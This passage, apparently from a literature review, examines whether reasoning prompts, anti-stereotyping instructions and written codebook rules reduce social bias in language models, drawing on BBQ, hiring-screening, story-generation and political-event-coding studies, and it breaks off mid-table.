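The deletion results probably exaggerate the role of stereotypes. GPT-4o saw the correct answer while rating the steps, so it may have marked a step as biased partly because it led to the wrong answer. Removing such steps would help even if they were not biased.

### Ambiguous and clear questions

These experiments used BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes about people from different social groups. In one scene, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is "unknown" because the scene doesn't say. Another version adds that the granddaughter was struggling with the app, so the right answer is the granddaughter.

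Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason before answering. They found stereotypes more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers, in a case study of the questions about age, though some correct answers contained one or two biased steps as well. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, compared the same pairs of models and one more. The two teams agree about clear questions and disagree about ambiguous ones:

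| Models | Study | Accuracy on ambiguous questions, ordinary → reasoning | Accuracy on clear questions, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Wu and colleagues | 82% → 90% | 79% → 95% |
| Llama, 8B | Luo and colleagues | 80.0% → 78.9% | 87.7% → 90.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | Wu and colleagues | 93% → 95% | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen, 32B | Luo and colleagues | 98.7% → 91.7% | 89.7% → 95.4% |
| Qwen, 7B | Luo and colleagues | 92.9% → 84.3% | 83.6% → 86.2% |

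The results may differ partly because the baselines did. Luo and colleagues asked the ordinary models to reason in writing too, so they compared two kinds of reasoning, while Wu and colleagues asked those models only for a final answer and so compared reasoning with none. Wu and colleagues also included two large extra sets of questions, one on race combined with gender and one on race combined with social class.

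Luo and colleagues then switched off the models' reasoning by filling in the thinking section with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 84.3% to 26.1% for the small Qwen model and from 78.9% to 63.6% for Llama. This is weak evidence that reasoning prevents stereotyping, because these models had been trained to depend on reasoning and may do badly at any task without it.

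### Why one test can show a gain and another a loss

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to questions about gender for five open models. Every question was ambiguous, so the correct answer was always "unknown". On the BBQ benchmark, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 43% to 76% for Llama-8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B. But it fell from 82% to 75% for Qwen-7B on StereoSet, and from 85% to 68% on SocioEconomicQA for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

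They call the effect "superficial and unreliable" and suspect that the models had learned the older benchmarks in training. SocioEconomicQA was the only one of the four benchmarks released after all five models' training data ended, and the only one where the reasoning contained openly biased statements. Some of the reasoning also contained verbatim BBQ text that wasn't in the prompt. But familiarity with the benchmarks can't fully explain the effect, because reasoning also helped Llama and Mistral on SocioEconomicQA (from 22% to 31% and from 65% to 79%).

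The evidence for "superficial" is weaker than the evidence for "unreliable". Pearman and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a model's answer from its internal activity, and the classifiers mostly worked with or without reasoning. The researchers take this to mean that the bias remains inside the model. But a model has to represent the answer it is about to give, so predicting the answer from that activity doesn't show that the underlying association is unchanged.

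The most favourable results come from a different kind of task. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of words and asked them to pair each word with one of two groups, for example "Ben" or "Julia" with words about careers and families. A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. They averaged the scores over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each:

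| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted to reason) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. Claude's drop is more convincing because only the reasoning setting changed.

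Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words that have no social content but tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change any model's results, so it apparently doesn't weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in training, and developers train models to avoid racial stereotypes but not to treat words like "cause" neutrally.

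If that is right, reasoning might not lower an inflated oppression score. A model that has learned to give weight to discrimination could use its reasoning steps to justify a higher score for Algerians as fair. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the finding that overestimates outnumber underestimates.

### What could reconcile the results?

The type of task probably matters most. On BBQ and similar tests, a model can avoid stereotyping by declining to answer, and reasoning can help it detect that the scene lacks evidence. The oppression scale has no "unknown" option. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two scenes was more plausible when only the person's caste, religion, region or tribe differed, and counted a refusal to choose as the best response. Reasoning increased refusals considerably for Gemma-27B, made no difference for Llama models and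 slightly reduced them for Mixtral, whereas adding "None of the above" increased refusals for every model in the comparison.

The two tasks also differ in whether the model needs outside knowledge. An oppression score requires facts about the social group, but on BBQ, bringing in such facts is a warning sign because the scene contains everything the model needs.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain when reasoning helps and when it hurts. Luo and colleagues' results fit the idea that reasoning helps on clear questions and hurts on ambiguous ones, but Wu and colleagues' results don't, and Pearman and colleagues found both gains and losses on ambiguous questions. "Indian" is also ambiguous in a different way from the cab scene. The respondent knew what the word meant, and a model can make a good guess from the country, but nothing in the cab scene favours either person.

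Trained reasoning might be better than prompted reasoning. Llama, the only model in Apsel and Jones's test that reasoned because of a prompt, didn't improve. But Gemini, which had built-in reasoning, barely improved, and QwQ often did worse when prompted to reason. All three models in the oppression study reasoned only because of the prompt.

Newer models seem less likely to get worse when they reason step by step. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on moral dilemmas in which only a person's demographic details changed. With reasoning on, three models became more consistent and none became less so. But the test had only ten such dilemmas, so DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement from 0.30 to 0.10 amounts to two dilemmas. Average reasoning length also ranged from 33 tokens (word fragments) per answer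 for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

Current models may also show GPT-4o mini's pattern, in which reasoning improves the ordering but doesn't produce more exact matches. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models imitate individual survey respondents. Turning reasoning on changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, but in one set of conditions it raised the correlation in every comparison, in one case from 0.504 to 0.590. A researcher who needs only the order of the groups might care less about the step-by-step prompt's higher error than about its correlation.

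### Free reasoning and reasoning under rules

Reasoning may work better when the model has a rule to reason with. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning with a guided prompt that also told the model to use only the information provided and to be aware of possible bias. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the guided prompt cut Qwen3-14B's error rate from 1.30% to 0.16%. On clear ones, it raised the rate from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because the model answered "unknown" when the scene contained the answer. BBQ has equal numbers of both kinds, so the overall error rate more than doubled, from about 6% to 15%. The change of prompt affected GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, much less.

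The no-evidence rule for oppression scores carries a similar risk. It defaults to a low score instead of "unknown", so a model that applied it too readily would underrate groups whose exclusion is well documented.

Ramineni and colleagues also looked for reasoning patterns that predict stereotyped answers. The strongest predictor was overthinking, which they define as excessive doubt or complexity, such as returning to the same options more than three times. Overthinking was more strongly linked to biased answers under the guided prompt. This doesn't show that overthinking causes bias, since a confusing question could produce both.

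More specific rules did better in an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who asked models to review their own reasoning for two faults: repeating a stereotype as the main justification and adding information that the scene didn't contain. The small Qwen reasoning model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 91.0% on ambiguous questions and fell from 86.2% to 84.3% on clear ones. When Feng and colleagues gave the same model a more general instruction to correct its biases, its BBQ accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.0%.

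How much the definitions contributed is unclear. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 78.9% to 87.0% with both definitions, and still reached 85% or 86% with either one removed. Luo and colleagues did not run the same review without any definitions, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

Tran and colleagues conclude that reasoning under rules works better than "unguided" step-by-step reasoning, but their experiment doesn't test this. The rule-guided prompt never asked for reasoning before the rating, and the step-by-step prompt did include guidance, in the form of three questions that arguably steered the model in the wrong direction. Testing the claim would require two prompts that both ask for written reasoning before the rating. One would include the six rules. The other would omit them and ask for reasoning in neutral terms, so that the three questions didn't distort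 the comparison.

A further version could turn the rules into questions. The model would first state which group the label most likely means in that country, then list the laws and institutions that excluded or favoured the group, and then apply the threshold for a 4 or 5. If misreading the label early on causes the large errors, the first question should remove many of them, including the 5 for "Indian". If the original questions push scores upwards, replacing them with neutral ones should help about as much, even without a question about the label.

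Researchers also haven't compared oppression scores from a current model with its built-in reasoning on and off, with and without the rules. That comparison would show whether the poor result applies to step-by-step reasoning in general or only to three older models and one set of questions.

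## Do instructions against stereotyping work in other tasks?

Instructions against stereotyping have worked well in simple tests and much less reliably in realistic ones. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and varied the person's race, gender and age. Karvonen and Marks (2025) report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that adding a plain statement that these characteristics must not influence the decision effectively reduced the bias.

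The scenarios had faults. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) checked all 70 and discarded five. In one, "yes" meant permanently suspending the person's account, although the analysis treated "yes" as the favourable answer. The texts also differed in ways other than race, gender and age. These faults distort estimates of how biased a model is, but they matter less for the effect of an instruction, which is measured by comparing answers to the same texts with and without the instruction. Whether the effect holds in other tasks is a more serious question.

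### Prohibitions and appeals to fairness

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write short stories about a character with one fixed characteristic, such as a religion or an income level, and recorded which other characteristics the models added. They counted a pairing as an association if it was statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected. For example, if 10% of all characters worked in finance but 25% of Jewish characters did, that pairing would be 2.5 times as common as expected. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated the associations, and the researchers called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

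To test fairness instructions, researchers ran 3,555 prompts in three versions. One had no fairness instruction, another asked for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the third asked for an unbiased story that "does not propagate or rely on stereotypes".

| Instruction | Harmful associations | All associations found in at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 393 |
| Appeal to fairness | 94 | 379 |
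| Prohibition of stereotypes | 81 | 327 |

The appeal to fairness made no measurable difference. The prohibition clearly reduced the total, but the fall in harmful associations could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correction for three comparisons). With the prohibition, 30 of the original 94 harmful associations disappeared and 17 new ones appeared, a net reduction of 13. With the appeal to fairness, 17 disappeared and 17 appeared, so some turnover seems to come with any change of wording.

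The prohibition also doesn't seem to have reduced harmful associations more than others. Harmful associations fell by 14%, while associations of all kinds fell by 17%. The prohibition may just have made the models' characters less predictable.

Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that an explicit prohibition works where a general request to be fair does not. But the prohibition is also more specific. It names the fault to avoid, while "fairness and objectivity" could mean many things in a story. An equally specific positive instruction, such as one to choose each character's job independently of religion, might work just as well. The no-evidence rule in the oppression prompt is specific in the same way as the prohibition.

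The main part of the study used no fairness instruction. It covered ten languages and found that stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt. When a model produced a harmful association, about half the time it did so in only one or two languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural living and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. Other associations, such as the one between women and administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

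An instruction that works in English may have to counter different stereotypes in Hindi or Arabic. The oppression prompt is in English, but it can contain a French answer like "algérien" or a Spanish one like "Blanca". Le Jeune and colleagues translated whole prompts, so their results don't show whether a single foreign word has a similar effect. Researchers could test this by scoring "algérien" and "Algerian" separately for the same country.

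### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when a prompt looks more like one that an employer might use. Seven models read real résumés for jobs in information technology and decided whether to interview each applicant. The researchers changed only the name and pronouns on a résumé to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, so they could attribute any consistent difference in interview rates to those cues. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

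1. A short reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups.
3. An instruction to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups.
4. A long statement of principles, including a warning that a well-meaning system can still favour one group.

In the simple version of the test, the average gap between Black and white applicants was no more than about two percentage points on any model. The gender gap was larger on GPT-4o, which already favoured women by almost four points.

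The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, every model favoured Black applicants under every instruction. The table gives the gap in interview rates in percentage points.

| Model | Legal reminder | Warning | Hidden assumptions | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
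| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Mistral had the largest gap, about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions. Women also had an advantage over men in most cases, usually a smaller one. No instruction was best on every model. The legal reminder had the best result of the four on GPT-4o and the worst on Claude. Averaged over the seven models, the gaps range from 6.4 points with the warning to 8.5 with the statement of principles, and the longest and most detailed instruction did no better than the others. Each figure comes from only 220 to 240 pairs of applications, so differences of a few points could be chance.

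The direction of the gap might mean that the models overcorrected for discrimination. The gap remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's text about diversity, an obvious possible cause. They report no results for the realistic test without an anti-bias instruction, so their results show that the instructions failed to prevent the gap, but not whether the instructions reduced it, increased it or had no effect.

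Leniency may explain part of the success in the simple test. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants there but only 40% once the prompt included details from Meta. When a model accepts almost everyone, few of its decisions are close enough for a name to change the outcome. Among the four open models, the two whose acceptance rates fell most, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, also developed the largest gaps. Leniency can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o accepted only about three-quarters of applicants in the simple test, yet its racial gap was about one point.

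In another part of the study, asking Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to reason briefly before deciding mostly removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also made screening stricter by limiting interviews to roughly the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the models' written reasoning and found no mention of race or gender. Scoring oppression involves many close decisions, such as whether a group is a 3 or a 4, so it is probably more like strict screening than lenient screening.

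Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the models' internal activity. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black people and texts about white people, which gave them a direction that tracks race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction:

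*v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1), *v·u* is the activation's position along it and *b* is the midpoint. If texts about white people averaged 3 along this direction and texts about Black people averaged −1, every résumé would end up at 1, whatever the name on it. They did the same for gender.

This kept the average gap below 2.5 points in every setting, although single instructions still produced gaps of up to 5.4 points. As side effects, Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and accepted 67% of applicants in the realistic test instead of 54%. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use it only on the four open models.

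### How an instruction can reduce bias and make answers worse

Christian and Mazor used a stricter test. They rewrote 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios so that only the person's race and gender varied, and added a version of each that mentioned neither. A model's answer to that version is its blinded answer. If an instruction to ignore race and gender works perfectly, the model should give its blinded answer even when the scenario states both.

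They measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A log-odds of 0 means that the two are equally likely, and a log-odds of 1.34 means a 79% chance of "yes". This table shows the average distance from the blinded answer for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1:

| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
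| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones but mostly reduced the average differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people significantly.

An invented example shows how both can happen. A model considers the same loan application from a man and from a woman, and its answer has a log-odds of 1 when the applicant's gender is hidden.

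| | Man | Woman | Gap between them | Average distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Ignore gender" | 4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The instruction almost closes the gap between the man and the woman, but the model is now far more likely to approve either application than it would be without knowing the applicant's gender. Similarly, in the experiment, the instruction to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to answer yes in general.

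Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions in different scenarios. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. A similar reversal occurred in a separate test on disputes between a user and another person. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by 9.34 on average, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.94.

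The distances may look worse than they are, for two reasons. The blinded answers apparently came from prompts without the extra instruction, so some of the distance may come from adding a sentence to the prompt rather than from a failure to ignore race and gender. Large differences in log-odds can also matter little in practice. Starting from even odds, a shift of 3.85 gives a 97.9% chance of "yes" and a shift of 4.64 gives 99.0%, a difference that would rarely change the decision.

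In the oppression study, by contrast, Tran and colleagues measured how far scores were from the coders' labels, but not whether the errors consistently favoured some groups over others.

### Asking a copy that has not seen the information

Christian and Mazor also let the models find out their blinded answer instead of guessing it. A model could write a version of the scenario without race or gender, send it to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the original, and read the copy's answer before giving its own.

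The models often failed to use this option well on their own. They used it in 24–30% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told only not to discriminate. Their rewritten scenarios also revealed gender through pronouns, which Qwen left in 65–78% of them and GPT-4.1 in 18–33%, depending on the instruction.

When the researchers supplied a properly blinded answer, both models usually adopted it. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. This success is partly due to the test's design, since a model that copies the blinded answer will match it, but the models were free to reject that answer.

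Removing the information within the same conversation did not work nearly as well. The researchers showed the models the full scenario, then a redacted version, and asked them to consider only the second. Differences between groups were no longer significant, but the average distance from the blinded answer was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, far more than with no instruction. Information that a model is told to disregard is still in its context when it answers, whereas a fresh copy of the model never receives it.

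### The best method depends on the model

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, which Tran and colleagues also used. The first adds a warning about a particular type of bias. The second asks the model to recheck its first answer, remove any bias and answer again, a method based on the self-debiasing prompts of Gallegos and colleagues. The third has the model rewrite the question to avoid a biased response, then answer the new version in a fresh session. The fourth asks the model to reason step by step about how to avoid a named bias.

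The researchers used only the ambiguous questions from BBQ. The scores below are the percentage of answers that did not follow the stereotype.

| Model | No instruction | Warning | Recheck | Rewrite | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.9 | 56.5 | 79.2 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 52.6 | 82.7 | 95.5 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
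| DeepSeek-7B | 53.9 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 85.5 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama-8B) | 46.8 | 57.3 | 80.9 | 71.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 61.3 | 91.3 | 78.4 | 92.0 |

Every method helped every model, but by very different amounts. The warning barely raised Llama's score but raised DeepSeek-7B's by about 20 points. Step-by-step reasoning was the best method for five of the models, yet it helped DeepSeek-7B less than any other method did.

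The task mattered as much as the model. On a second test, of multi-turn conversations, the warning raised GPT-4o mini's score from 66% to 94%, while rewriting raised it only to 72%. Xu and colleagues suggest that long conversations are harder to rewrite coherently. In their tests of Qwen2.5 models, the prompts generally helped larger models more. Newer and larger models may therefore respond better to instructions, although the company details still produced gaps of 7 to 9 points on the commercial models in the hiring study.

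Much of the improvement on BBQ came from models declining to choose. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini's share of "unknown" answers rose from 20% to 88%. "Unknown" was the right answer to every question in the test, so excessive caution could not lower a model's score. Such caution is a risk on clear questions, where Ramineni and colleagues' guided prompt caused many more errors.

The scoring also rewards guesses that go against the stereotype. After rechecking its answers, GPT-4o mini scored 79%, but only 44% of its answers were "unknown". The score also includes the 36% in which it picked the less stereotypical person without evidence. For an oppression score, an unfounded guess against the stereotype would also be an error.

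Models also differed in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026). Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and asked three models to describe or judge the writer. Without any added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the writer lazy for 3 of the 15 Standard American English sentences and 10 of the 15 African American English ones. Phi-4 Mini did so for 3 and 8.

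Step-by-step reasoning effectively reduced bias in Claude Haiku. The only method that helped consistently on all three models was to have one model call write an answer, a second criticise it for unsupported or stereotyped inferences, and a third revise it. The study is small and exploratory, and its bias scores came from another language model, which may share some of the stereotypes. Still, a prompt can evoke a group without naming it, so an instruction to ignore race may not help if nothing in the text mentions race.

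### What could carry over to oppression scores?

The more successful instructions tend to name a specific fault. The prohibition in the story experiment named one, and Luo and colleagues asked models to check their reasoning for two defined faults. The six rules for oppression scores are more specific than either. But specific wording is not always enough, since the instructions in the hiring study were also fairly specific and none worked reliably.

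A separate checking step has better support. Rechecking an answer, rewriting the question and having another model call criticise a draft all gave the model more than one pass at the problem. For oppression scores, a second call could check the first rating and its explanation against the six rules. It might catch an explanation that relied on a recent event or never identified the group. It would be less likely to catch a mistake it would also have made, such as misreading "Indian". Extra passes also use more tokens. In Xu and colleagues' test on Llama, the rewriting method used nearly six times as many as the warning.

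The BBQ results also support adding an "insufficient evidence" answer to the oppression scale. This answer would let a model distinguish groups with little history of oppression from groups it has little information about. Researchers would need to check that models didn't overuse it for groups with well-documented histories.

The blinded-copy method hides the group from the decision-maker. That can work for a loan decision, which a loan officer can make without knowing the applicant's race, but it is impossible here because rating a group's historical oppression requires knowing which group it is. Editing a model's activations would also fail, because it would weaken the distinctions that the score depends on.

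Researchers could still hide the group's name from part of the process. One model call would list the laws and institutions that had excluded or favoured the group, with dates. A separate call would apply the five-level scale to that list, with the name replaced by "Group A". This might stop the name from raising or lowering the score. But stereotypes could still influence which facts the first call selected, and the facts would often identify the group anyway. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges even when the résumés had no names, and a list that mentioned slavery and segregation would be much easier to recognise.

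## Do models follow written rules, or only score better with them?

A model with the rule-guided prompt might give "Canadian" a 1 because it followed the national-label rule, under which the word refers to the dominant group, or because it already associated the word with white Canadians. The answer matches the coders' label in both cases, but only the first shows rule adherence, which means that a model's answers depend on the written rules. To detect adherence, researchers have to change the rules and check whether the answers change accordingly. Tran and colleagues made only one such change, adding all six rules at once. Tests on other coding tasks suggest that models use written rules to some extent, but that a good score doesn't reliably indicate how closely they follow them.

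### Four kinds of consistency

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested seven open models on yes-or-no questions about 1,400 political texts, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 11% of the texts that three human coders agreed about, and on 41% of those they disagreed about. Gemma 3 27B did so on 1% and 2%. Gemma's consistency on the disputed texts doesn't make its answers more reliable, since careful people read those texts differently.

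A model is consistent across rewordings if its answer stays the same when the phrasing of the prompt changes but the meaning doesn't. It is consistent across similar cases if it gives equivalent scores to people who describe themselves in equivalent ways. The human coders in the oppression study may not have been consistent across similar cases, since they scored "magrebin" and "North African" differently.

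Models can also agree with each other. In the seven studies where the human coders were most reliable, two models picked at random from the 13 would disagree about 7.5% of the time on texts that the coders agreed about and 25% of the time on the rest.

Agreement with reference labels doesn't establish any of these four kinds of consistency. Gemini's 203 matches with the rule-guided prompt came from one run of one wording, and a second wording could produce 203 matches on a different set of respondents. Consistency also doesn't show that a model follows the rules. A model that answered 3 to everything would be perfectly consistent, and several models could all ignore a rule in the same way.

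### A better codebook and unstable answers

The most detailed recent test of whether models follow written rules is *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026). Four models read short news texts in which one actor does something to another, and assigned each action to one of 15 categories. The categories come from a codebook, which defines them and gives coders rules for difficult cases. For example, if an activist announces a hunger strike against Algerian security forces, the action is a threat. If the activist carries out the strike, it is a protest, and if the activist ends it after negotiations, it is yielding. A model that relied only on the words "hunger strike" would put all three in the same category and get at least two wrong.

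The researchers measured performance with macro-F1. Suppose that ten texts describe protests and a model labels eight texts as protests, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall, the share of real protests that it found, is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 combines the two:

2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. These are the averages for the four models, with a second column for the easier task of telling cooperation from conflict:

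| Prompt | Macro-F1, 15 categories | Macro-F1, cooperation or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 | 0.893 |
| Short definitions added | 0.574 | 0.906 |
| Examples and boundary rules added | 0.633 | 0.914 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.477 | 0.807 |

Written guidance helped a lot with fine distinctions but very little with the broad one, which the models could mostly make from the names alone. The boundary rules resemble the six rules for oppression scores. One boundary rule is to count peacekeepers sent to help as aid, not military mobilisation. The researchers added the examples and boundary rules together, so they can't tell which helped.

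In the table, step-by-step reasoning cancelled most of the benefit of the codebook. However, on a subset of 312 texts that the researchers used for further tests, the codebook prompt was slightly more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than without it (64.2% against 61.9%). The two comparisons use different measures and texts, but because their results disagree, the table is weak evidence against reasoning in general.

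The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook. The names and definitions stayed the same, so a model that followed the codebook should have given the same answers. On average, 21.2% of the answers changed, compared with 25.5% when the codebook had only short definitions.

Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%. About 66 of each model's 312 answers changed, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving only about two more correct answers per model. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the order didn't matter. In a smaller comparison, such as one between protests in two countries, the gains and losses might not cancel out.

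### What happened when the names changed

Two further tests changed the names of the categories. In the generic-label test, the researchers replaced each name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1" but kept the definitions, so the models could no longer answer from the familiar meaning of a name. Their weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to how common it is, was still 0.519 with the fullest codebook, compared with only 0.152 with labelled examples but no full definitions. This difference is good evidence that the models were using the definitions.

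The swapped-label test gave each definition the name of a different category. In the researchers' example, the definition of a threat was labeled "AID", so a model following the codebook should have answered "AID" for a report that North Korea threatened to shell a Christmas tree. The model answered "THREATEN" instead. The models' weighted F1 was 0.081 with the fullest codebook and at most 0.191 with any prompt.

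He and colleagues acknowledge that both results are harder to interpret because they renamed the entries but kept some of the original names in the instructions and definitions. In the swapped-label prompt, a protest to request something still counted as "PROTEST", and "Label: THREATEN" still appeared as a sample answer. A model that answered "THREATEN" may have been following this leftover text rather than ignoring the definition. The leftover names might also explain why the fullest codebook did worse than the short definitions on both tests, since its instructions include more of them. The order test doesn't have this problem, so it is the strongest evidence of the three.

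All four models were open, had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and are now about two years old. The findings probably apply better to the models in the oppression study, which are also old, than to the strongest models of late 2026. Six rules should also be easier to follow than definitions of 15 categories with examples. Nobody gave the altered codebooks to human coders, who might also make mistakes when the definition of a threat is labeled "AID".

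*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes a failure called "decision stickiness", but it also warns that models will confidently apply an incorrect definition if the prompt supplies one. This suggests that disobedience isn't the only problem, since a model can also do damage by following a badly written rule.

### Rules that a model could not have guessed

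Much of this approach comes from Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs* (2024). They point out that two projects can define "protest" differently. One American project includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while the CAMEO codebook for political events excludes them. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest would label such a rally the same way for both projects and be wrong for one of them.

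The framework has five stages. Researchers first write the codebook in a fixed format, with separate places for definitions, clarifications and examples. They then run tests that need no human labels, such as whether the model can name the category when given a definition copied from the codebook. Next they measure the model's performance on a small hand-coded sample, and then analyse its errors. If the results are still poor, they train the model on human-coded examples.

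One of their seven tests uses an arbitrary exclusion. The researchers added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present, so there are four combinations to get right:

| | No elephant in the document | Elephant in the document |
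|---|---|---|
| No exclusion in the codebook | Category applies | Category applies |
| Exclusion in the codebook | Category applies | Category does not apply |

No model could have learned from its training text that the presence of elephants rules out a category of political violence, so it can only produce the right pattern of answers by using the rule. The two small models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly.

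Halterman and Keith also removed parts of a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. With the full codebook, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.53. Removing parts generally lowered the score, but once only the category names and definitions were left, removing the definitions raised it. In another case, the model put a statement in favour of education funding under welfare, although the category's definition explicitly excludes education.

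Training on nearly 21,000 coded reports raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82. This large gain in agreement with the coders isn't evidence that the model follows the codebook. With that many examples, a model can learn how the coders tend to decide, including habits that the codebook doesn't mention.

### When the rules or the labels are at fault

Unclear rules can also cause disagreement. In one task on texts about international crises, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared an underspecified codebook with a revised one that had clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B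 did worse with the revised codebook's longer instructions.

When the rules changed, the better models' classifications shifted along with the humans'. This is some evidence that the models follow written rules, since the classifications of a model that ignored them wouldn't have shifted this way, but it comes from only one task with 100 texts. In a wider comparison of 64 prompts across all 14 studies, including explicit classification rules raised agreement with the humans by about three percentage points, more than any other part of the prompt. Giving the model a role added about one point, and a cue to reason step by step added less than one.

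Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit that looks for the source of each disagreement. Researchers find the categories where a model does worst, read five to ten of the affected texts for each pattern of error, and decide which of four causes is most likely. The same four causes would cover the disputed oppression scores:

| Cause | Example from the oppression task |
|---|---|
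| The model misapplies a clear rule | "Canadian" in Canada gets a 4 despite the national-label rule (invented) |
| The rule is ambiguous but fixable | "Indian" in the United States, where "that country" could mean either one |
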